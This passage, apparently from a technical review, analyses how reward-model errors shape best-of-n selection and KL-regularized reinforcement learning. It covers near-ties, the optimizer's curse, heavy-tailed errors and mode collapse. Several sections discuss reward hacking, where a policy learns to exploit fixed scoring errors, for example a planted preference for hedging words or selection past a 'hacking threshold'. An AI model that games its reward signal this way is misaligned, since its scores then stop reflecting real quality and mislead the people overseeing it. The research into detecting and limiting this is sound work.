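It is also unclear how much a poor Ties result matters in practice. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average benchmark scores correlated strongly with performance on these tests (0.87), but their Ties scores correlated less. The researchers attribute this to the tests, none of which measures what Ties does. For example, a test of correctness would not detect that a model always names the same color.

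### An error that a policy can learn

The derivation treats a reward model's error as a random draw, although the error for any given answer is fixed. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the randomness comes from which answers the policy produces.

Training samples answers repeatedly. "Djokovic" scores 18 points higher than "Farah" every time, so each repetition pushes the policy further toward "Djokovic", and more training strengthens the error.

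For a single prompt, a policy could learn to exploit any fixed error in the reward model's scores, even one with no pattern. What it learns carries over to other prompts only if the errors share a pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues tested such a case by building a preference for hedging words, such as "possibly", into a reward model's training data. In 20% of the pairs, the answers were equally correct and differed only in whether they hedged. A policy trained with this reward model learned to hedge heavily, and its answers became less correct. Because the researchers planted this preference, the experiment shows that a policy can exploit such an error, but not how often ordinary reward models contain one.

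In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found signs of the same kind of learning without planting anything. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and regularly had several reward models rank each policy's summaries. The reward models agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The researchers conclude that a policy becomes highly tuned to the particular reward model that trained it. Part of the growing disagreement may have arisen because the summaries became less like those in the reward models' training data.

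### Same data, different reward models

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If a score gap between two answers reflects a real difference in quality, it should still appear when the reward model is trained with a different seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, one for every combination of five pretraining seeds and five preference-training seeds. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries and chat answers was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Some of the top candidates were probably nearly tied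 in quality, which would explain why equally accurate models chose differently, but the study did not measure how close they were.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides evidence specifically about equal answers. The researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and ran them on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The standard deviation was 7.2 percentage points on Ties and 1.1 points on the overall score. Ties makes up a sixth of the overall score, so its variation alone would give that score a standard deviation of 1.2 points, enough to account for all the variation observed. When the researchers repeated the training with the same seed, the standard deviation on Ties was only 0.8 points, so rounding differences in the hardware cannot explain the variation between seeds. The scoring of Ties probably exaggerates this variation, because one misplaced answer can fail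 a whole prompt. The results also do not show whether any two correct answers swapped places.

The starting model also matters. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from seven starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward models' overall scores ranged from 65% to 73%, but their Ties scores ranged from 54% to 88%.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring layers on top of one shared network and compared their scores for the same answers. The scores typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. This spread could be harmless if each layer only used a different zero point, but the gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, which different zero points cannot explain. The pairs came from the original *RewardBench*, where one answer is meant to be clearly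 better, so the study does not isolate near-ties. It may also understate the disagreement between fully separate models, because the ten layers shared the rest of the network.

The two answers about a running routine in HH-RLHF come closer to a direct test, since the ten reward models disagreed about which was better. Averaging the scores of many models would largely remove this kind of error, but not an error that all of them share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every reward model in a group could give a high score to the same long-winded reply that failed to answer the question.

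## What happens when the best of n close candidates is selected?

The reward model tends to overrate the answer that best-of-n selects, usually by more as n grows. Drawing more answers also brings the top candidates closer together in quality, so the reward model has to detect smaller differences.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each learned score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 learned scores averages about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

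For normal quality and error with mean zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the part of a score that reflects true quality:

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true quality is 1.77, about the same as that of the fourth-best of 100 answers. The rest of the winner's score is error. A perfect scorer would have picked an answer of quality 2.51.

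| n | Winning score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect scorer | Winning score if all answers are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

The last two columns match because both give the highest of n standard normal draws, which represent true quality when the scorer is perfect and scoring error when the answers are tied. In the tied case, true quality stays at 0 however large n becomes, but someone who sees only the winning score would think the answers were steadily improving.

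When analysts recommend the option with the highest estimated value, its actual value falls short of the estimate on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and they call the average shortfall the expected disappointment.

The expected disappointment is largest when the options' true values are equal, and it shrinks as those values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the figures from their original simulation, but this pattern remained. For two options whose estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.56 if the true values are equal, 0.44 if they differ by 1, 0.21 if they differ by 2 and 0.06 if they differ by 3. When the options are far apart, errors rarely decide which one wins, so the winner's estimate is only slightly too high on average.

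Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand. In the example with 100 answers, halving every score turns the winning 3.55 into an accurate forecast of 1.77. The same answer still wins because the order of the scores stays the same. The adjustment can change the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75. An answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1, so it should win.

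### More candidates make closer contests

The best and second-best of n answers tend to be closer in quality when n is larger. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the expected gap between them is 1.13 for n = 2, 0.54 for n = 10 and 0.36 for n = 100. For large n, the gap is roughly 1/√(2 ln n). This is because the best answer lies near √(2 ln n), where the tail of the distribution falls off almost exponentially at a rate of about √(2 ln n). The expected gap between the top two draws from an exponential tail is one divided by its rate.

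The top answers in a larger pool are therefore harder for a reward model to order correctly. If each answer's score had an error with standard deviation 1, the model would correctly order two answers 1.13 apart about 79% of the time, but two answers 0.36 apart only about 60% of the time. Confusing the top two also does less harm in a larger pool, since taking the second-best of 100 answers instead of the best loses only 0.36 on average. The loss in the example is larger, at 0.74, because the pool contains many good answers and errors often give the highest score to one ranked below second.

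How the gap between the two best candidates changes as n grows depends on the shape of the quality distribution. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks much faster. If quality has an exponential tail, the gap does not shrink. On a question with one right answer, many candidates may be correct and therefore tie exactly for best.

### Only the order of the scores counts

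*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Doubling every score, or compressing the scores into a narrow range without changing their order, doesn't change which answer wins. So when a well-calibrated reward model gives two nearly equal answers nearly equal scores, the small size of the gap has no effect on the selection. The winners also come mostly from a small part of the ranking. With n = 64, about half come from the top 1% of the answers that the model would give.

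If answers are otherwise equal in quality and score, any bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list, makes best-of-n select an answer with that feature whenever there is one. If half of a model's answers have the feature, best-of-10 returns one of them 99.9% of the time.

Other variation in the scores weakens this effect a great deal. Let the scores also vary with standard deviation 1, and let the feature add δ. An answer with score s then has the feature with probability

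1 / (1 + exp(−(δs − δ²/2)))

With a bonus of δ = 0.1, the winner has the feature about 54% of the time for n = 10, 56% for n = 100 and 58% for n = 1,000. Reaching 75% would require a winning score of about 11, which would take more than 10²⁷ draws. With a bonus of 0.5, the share reaches about 78% with only 100 draws.

A small bias almost entirely determines which candidate is selected when the scores differ in no other way, but it has little effect when other differences are ten times as large. Those other differences may reflect real quality, in which case selection mostly works as intended, or they may be noise.

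### When true quality levels off and when it falls

In the normal example, true quality keeps rising with n, at half the rate of the score. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, a higher score would always mean higher true quality on average. In their experiments true quality eventually fell, so this noise could not have been the only problem.

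Error with a heavy tail could produce such a fall. A heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, produces extreme values much more often than a light-tailed one such as the normal. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1 and an answer scores 6. If the error is also normal with standard deviation 1, a quality above 3 and an error above 3 occur together about once in 550,000 draws, while an error above 6 occurs about once in a billion. The high score is therefore much more likely to come from good quality and a lucky error together than from a huge error alone. Suppose instead that the error exceeds any size t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A quality above 3 and an error above 3 then occur together about once in 20,000 draws, while an error above 6 occurs once in 216, so most answers that score this high are ordinary answers with a huge error.

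In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version for answers that score above a threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than quality's, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to where it started, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

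When quality has a limit, as when an answer is either right or wrong, Gui and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. The table shows them for a model that is right half the time, where a right answer has true quality 1 and a wrong one 0. It lists the chance that an answer with a given score is right, under three error distributions of scale 1. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a heavy one.

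| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

As n grows, the winning score rises and best-of-n moves down the table. With normal error, the winner eventually becomes almost certain to be right. With Laplace error, accuracy levels off at 73%, because each extra point of score is equally strong evidence. With Student's t error, accuracy rises at first and then falls back toward 50%.

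Quality may start to decline only when n is too large to matter in practice. In simulations up to n = 512, Gui and colleagues found that quality fell in every setting with a very heavy tail (Student's t with six or fewer degrees of freedom). With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is technically heavy, but quality was still rising at n = 512.

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were roughly normal in most tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. Kwa and colleagues think the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments more likely came from errors that depend on quality.

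The size of a reward model's errors can depend on an answer's quality even if the errors don't favor any level of quality on average. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's scores have a normal error with standard deviation 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and no error for the rest. The highest scores then go to these middling answers when their errors are large, so strong selection brings the average quality of the selected answer back to zero. Gui and colleagues show that strong selection can do worse than picking at random if the errors are largest for poor answers. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

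Uneven noise can also affect which of several equally good answers is selected. Suppose half of a model's answers are plain and half are unusual, and all are equally good. Both kinds get the same average score, but the scoring error is normal with standard deviation 1 for plain answers and 2 for unusual ones. Best-of-100 then returns an unusual answer about 99% of the time. Noise that favors no feature on average can still cause a consistent drift if its size depends on the feature.

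### Errors in rare answers

A reward model can also be accurate on almost every answer and badly wrong on a few. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-10 returns such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, best-of-1,000 63% and best-of-5,000 more than 99%. A test with ten draws would therefore barely show a flaw that would ruin a system using 5,000.

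Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem in general in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measure a reward model by its mean squared error over the original model's answers, so an error on a rare answer adds little to the total. Regret is how far the selected answer's true quality falls below that of a good comparison policy. Their upper limit on the regret of best-of-n has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √(n × mean squared error), because a larger pool is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

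Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret grows this fast, so a better proof could not remove the second part. These are worst cases, and many reward models will behave better. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret is proportional to the two-thirds power of the root-mean-square error, while other methods can achieve regret proportional to the error itself. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would give a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

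### What experiments have found

The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. They used its verdicts on 100,000 comparisons to train and test smaller reward models, then selected answers with those. As n increased, true quality rose and then fell along a curve of the form

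gain in true quality = d × (α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. More training data and larger reward models raised the peak.

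In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the height of the peak depends on the number of training comparisons, M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality and labeled up to 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and tested them with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln M), though ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model.

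The researchers repeated the experiment with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which is most likely to flip the label when two candidates are close. This changed a third of the labels, but the peak still grew in a similar way. They liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. In their theory, the best KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. In best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to that number, so a reward model trained on ten times as much relevant data can support about ten times as many draws.

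Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It may therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it does not imply that true quality must fall. If true quality rises and then falls, the turning point is the hacking threshold, beyond which further selection raises the score but lowers true quality.

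The theorem is useful because a developer who finds a peak can stop looking for a higher one. But Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let its quality be 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰. Best-of-n then gives an average quality of 1.39 for n = 2, 1.12 for n = 20 and 1.67 for n = 100, and the curve of average quality against n turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which this curve cannot have more turns than the curve of true quality against score rank.

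Khalaf and colleagues tested selection with small trained reward models of 44 million parameters, using a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained the small models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or 25% label noise, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. In others, the reward model was so poor that any selection made the answers worse.

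Accuracy rarely declined as n grew in data that Gui and colleagues took from a public benchmark with automatically checked answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks (65 combinations), with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of the scores were worse than average. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of these six, peaking at n = 2 and dropping by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, it fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points. These results are reassuring for small n, but 32 answers per prompt are too few to reveal an error that affects one answer in 1,000.

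### Less greedy ways to select

Soft best-of-n instead picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so higher-scoring answers are more likely to win. If λ is 1 and two answers score 0.1 apart, the higher one wins 52.5% of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this method responds to the size of the gap, so a small error in a near-tie has only a small effect. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

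Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a procedure that sets λ or n at the hacking threshold. It needs a sample of answers with both learned scores and trustworthy measures of true quality, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It converts the learned scores to ranks and finds the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. In one test, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. With their trained reward models, tuning n or λ also avoided the decline in true quality.

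Gui and colleagues use a simpler safeguard. They check on half of the prompts whether the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. If so, they limit n to the value that works best on those prompts. On the other half, this limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six problem cases, compared with always using n = 32. A version of soft best-of-n did about equally well.

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which sets a threshold based on the scores in the pool and accepts answers above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. The highest-scoring answer is more likely to be chosen than any other, but it isn't guaranteed to be. They prove that once n is large enough, drawing more answers cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. With 8,192 draws and a small reward model called OASST, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school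 mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, ArmoRM, ordinary best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences in their experiments were not statistically significant.

Another approach lowers the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to score wrongly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The prediction is poor for unusual answers, so they treat its error as a sign of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of that error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512, again with OASST as the reward model.

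| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline greatly on two of the tests and slightly on MATH-500. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better than any use of its score. The results therefore reflect how weak this reward model was on those tests as well as how well the penalty works.

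Cautious selection sacrifices some quality if the reward model is good. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that greedy selection is better when scores have light tails, because it finds the rare excellent answers, and that caution is better when tails are heavy. Their method estimates the tail from the scores and adjusts how greedy it is. It needs no measure of true quality, but the shape of the scores alone cannot show whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of how far the top scores spread out poorly predicted which reward models would fail, though they did not test the method by Hsu and colleagues directly.

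A penalty for unusual answers also affects which answer wins a near-tie. If two answers are equally good and have equal scores, the method by Yu and colleagues always picks the more typical one. This probably helps on mathematics problems, because correct solutions tend to resemble one another. For a poem or a list of shop names, it would slightly bias the choice toward familiar answers.

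## Why does reinforcement learning turn a small reward difference into a large change in behaviour?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty responds exponentially to the size of a score gap, whereas best-of-n ignores the size. A gap in favour of one answer multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At the small values of β that developers often use, a gap too small for any reader to notice can make the model give the favoured answer almost every time.

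### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training tries to maximize the sum, over all answers, of

probability × (score − β × log(probability / reference probability))

Suppose the policy moves a sliver of probability from tea to coffee. The total rises if the expression in brackets is larger for coffee than for tea. As coffee becomes more common, its logarithm grows and its bracket shrinks. At the optimum the bracket has the same value for every answer, since otherwise another small move would help. Solving for the probability gives

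optimal probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels from the ratio of two answers:

odds of A over B = reference odds × exp((score of A − score of B) / β)

The table applies this to coffee and tea when coffee scores 0.1 higher.

| β | Factor on coffee's odds | Coffee, if the reference policy gives it 50% | Coffee, if the reference policy gives it 10% |
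|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, which covers most of the table. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also describes 0.001 as common. At that value, the same reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1.

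The penalty for abandoning one of two equal answers is small, so a slight gain in reward can outweigh it. Going from an even split to all coffee raises the average score by 0.05. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is only 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.035 at β = 0.05, both less than the gain. At β = 0.05, stopping at 88% coffee is better still, because the last few percentage points add little to the score and raise the penalty fastest.

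Some developers set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models did this, raising β when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy had moved too little. A target limits how far the policy moves in total, but it doesn't prevent any particular near-tie from collapsing to one option. For example, a target of 7 would leave room for ten separate even splits to collapse.

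β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores, because only the ratio of the gap to β enters the formula. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. The two women's doubles champions at Wimbledon scored 6.5 points apart under Skywork V1 and 0.006 apart under ArmoRM. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the first gap would give one partner odds of about 10²⁸ to 1, and the second would give her 51.5%.

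### Errors in the exponent

When two answers are equally good, any gap between their scores is error, and the formula amplifies it like any other gap. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that optimizing a flawed reward multiplies each answer's ideal probability by exp(error/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. They conclude that the damage grows exponentially as the penalty β shrinks. The distortion in the answers' weights does grow this way, but the loss of true quality can't exceed the difference in quality between the best and worst answers.

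Averaging many reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that these errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so a small β requires a great many models. If a typical error in the reward gap between two answers is 0.1, averaging 25 models cuts it to 0.02. At β = 0.01, the odds then fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the favoured answer still appears 88% of the time.

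The formula describes the best possible policy under the objective, but real training may stop well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average score attainable at each KL divergence on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while three common training methods fell substantially below it. A policy below the limit scores lower than it could at the same KL divergence, but it may have lost just as much variety as a policy at the limit.

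### When the scores are exactly equal

In mathematics and programming, a checking program often gives every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, so all right answers tie. With a gap of zero the exponential factor is 1, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the odds between two right answers stay as they were in the reference policy. If the reference policy gave one of them nine times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, however small β is. Weakening the penalty therefore can't make a rare right answer more common relative to a frequent right answer.

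A small reward gap in favour of a rare answer can make it the more common one. The two answers become equally likely when the gap equals β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, times the natural logarithm of the reference odds. If those odds are 9 to 1 against the rare answer and β is 0.01, the required gap is 0.022. By the same formula, a strong penalty can leave the worse answer more likely. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one option had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the reference policy gave the first about 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the better option becomes the more likely one only when β is below about 0.13, and the simulated policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

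Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), builds this condition into the reward. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer that the reference policy gives most often. Rewards below the threshold stay the same, and every good answer gets

adjusted reward = anchor's reward + β × log(anchor's reference probability / answer's reference probability)

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels each good answer's reference probability and score, so all good answers become equally likely. In the 9-to-1 example, the frequent answer keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1.022.

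MARA removes small errors above the threshold, but it also removes real differences there and part of the KL penalty's protection. If the reward model wrongly puts a bizarre answer above the threshold, the ideal policy under MARA gives that answer as often as the sensible ones, even though the reference policy would almost never produce it.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a language model with 3 billion parameters to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The ordinary runs mostly settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to produce. The formula predicts that they should have kept the original odds, so something outside the formula must have pushed them the rest of the way to a single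 number.

The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On creative questions, MARA raised the score given by a second reward model, which was not used in training, from 1.28 to 1.45. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 to 4.1, within the margin of error. A variant with a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's, reached a score of 1.60 and 4.6 kinds of answer. Neither version clearly improved a measure of variety based on meaning. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 4–13% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, though the variation between runs was often as large as the gain.

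### Drift without a penalty

The missing force may come from the way training updates a policy. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that maximizes average reward with no penalty, in an idealized setting with infinitely small, exact steps. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. They prove that

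rate of change of log(odds of A over B) = probability of A × advantage of A − probability of B × advantage of B

An outcome's probability affects how much it is reinforced, because training reinforces an outcome only when the policy produces it. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more frequent one gets more reinforcement and becomes even more frequent, so the gap between them widens.

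Suppose a policy gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. In a numerical solution of the equations, the two right answers reach about 82% and 17% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. The ratio of the first to the second grows from 1.5 to more than 4, although both always earn the same reward. The drift then continues more slowly, because the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears.

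If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. The drift toward collapse therefore requires some worse outcomes, and Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse unavoidable even when rewards are equal. When rewards differ slightly, an early lead also may not last. If the frequent answer has a reward of 1 and the rare one 1.1, the frequent answer's probability may grow faster at first. Once the average reward exceeds 1, the frequent answer's advantage becomes negative and the rare one starts to catch up. In practice, training may end long before that happens.

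The paper's abstract describes the drift differently, as growth in the log-odds proportional to the reward difference. That holds for the natural gradient, another update rule, which removes the probability factors. Under that rule, training for a time t multiplies the original odds by exp(t × reward difference). This is the KL formula with β replaced by 1/t, so training longer without a KL penalty has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Options with exactly equal rewards keep their original odds.

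To counteract the drift, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome. In the same idealized setting, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. They added this adjustment to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each with the rest. If 12 of 16 answers reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, the adjusted rewards are 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the update favours the rarer outcome.

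One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, while the corrected version kept visiting both at similar rates. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles whose valid solutions they could list in full. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each trained model found.

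| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse-probability correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, although the first is from the best of 15 settings tried for that puzzle. The other settings found between 17.6% and 42.2%. Both methods also used a KL penalty in the puzzle tests, so the tests support the correction more directly than they support the theorem about training without that penalty.

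The correction suits checkable answers better than learned scores because it needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero. Rewards of 1.1 and 1 lead to a split of 52 to 48, but adding 10 to both rewards makes the split almost even. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero and can be negative. The method must also count how often each outcome occurs in a group. This is easy when the answers are numbers, but hard for essays because no two are identical.

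### Collapse when the model cannot represent the ideal

When right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a policy that always gives the same right answer has the same average reward as one that gives many different right answers. Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a KL penalty breaks this tie in principle. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with all wrong answers removed and the relative odds of the right ones unchanged. But a real model may be unable to represent that policy.

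Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is right if its first and last digits match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences right. The trained model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it can't produce all nine reliably, but it can be right every time by repeating a single digit.

| β | What the optimized model produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over many sequences |
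| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The ideal policy would produce one of the six correct sequences with unlike digits about 49% of the time. At a small β, any increase in the share of correct answers outweighs the KL penalty for losing those sequences. Dymetman notes that the same limited model could have stayed much closer to the ideal policy. But the version closest to it by forward KL divergence was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% before training, so someone who needs a single correct answer would prefer the collapsed model.

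Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for large language models, which are far more flexible than this one. However, flexibility may not be enough to prevent it. A model that could represent the ideal also collapsed when trained from the start with a very small β, because the steep early gains from being right pushed it toward a single answer. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

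With right-or-wrong rewards, β often doesn't need to be tiny. By Dymetman's formula, a model that is right half the time reaches 90% accuracy at a β of about 0.46, and one that is right 10% of the time reaches 90% at about 0.23. At β = 0.23, a spurious reward gap of 0.1 between two equally good answers would shift a 50–50 split only to 61–39.

Another option is to change the form of the penalty. Under a forward KL penalty, the optimal probability is proportional to the reference probability divided by (Λ − score), where Λ is a constant above the highest score. This grows much less steeply with the score than an exponential does. With an even reference policy, β = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, coffee's probability is about 95% instead of 99.995%. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) found that replacing the usual penalty improved accuracy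 on a single try and over many tries.

### When a slight majority becomes a near-certain answer

The same formula applies when a score gap reflects divided opinion instead of error. If a share p of people prefer coffee to tea and the reward model fits this share correctly, the Bradley-Terry gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Slocum and colleagues show that, if the reference policy is equally likely to choose either drink, the optimal policy chooses coffee with probability proportional to p^(1/β) and tea with probability proportional to (1 − p)^(1/β).

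| People who prefer coffee | Coffee at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.2% | 98.2% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The policy picks coffee 99% of the time when the score gap is about 4.6 times β. A 61% majority is enough at β = 0.1, and a 51.2% majority is enough at β = 0.01. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the split in opinion exactly, so a KL penalty doesn't always amplify a majority.

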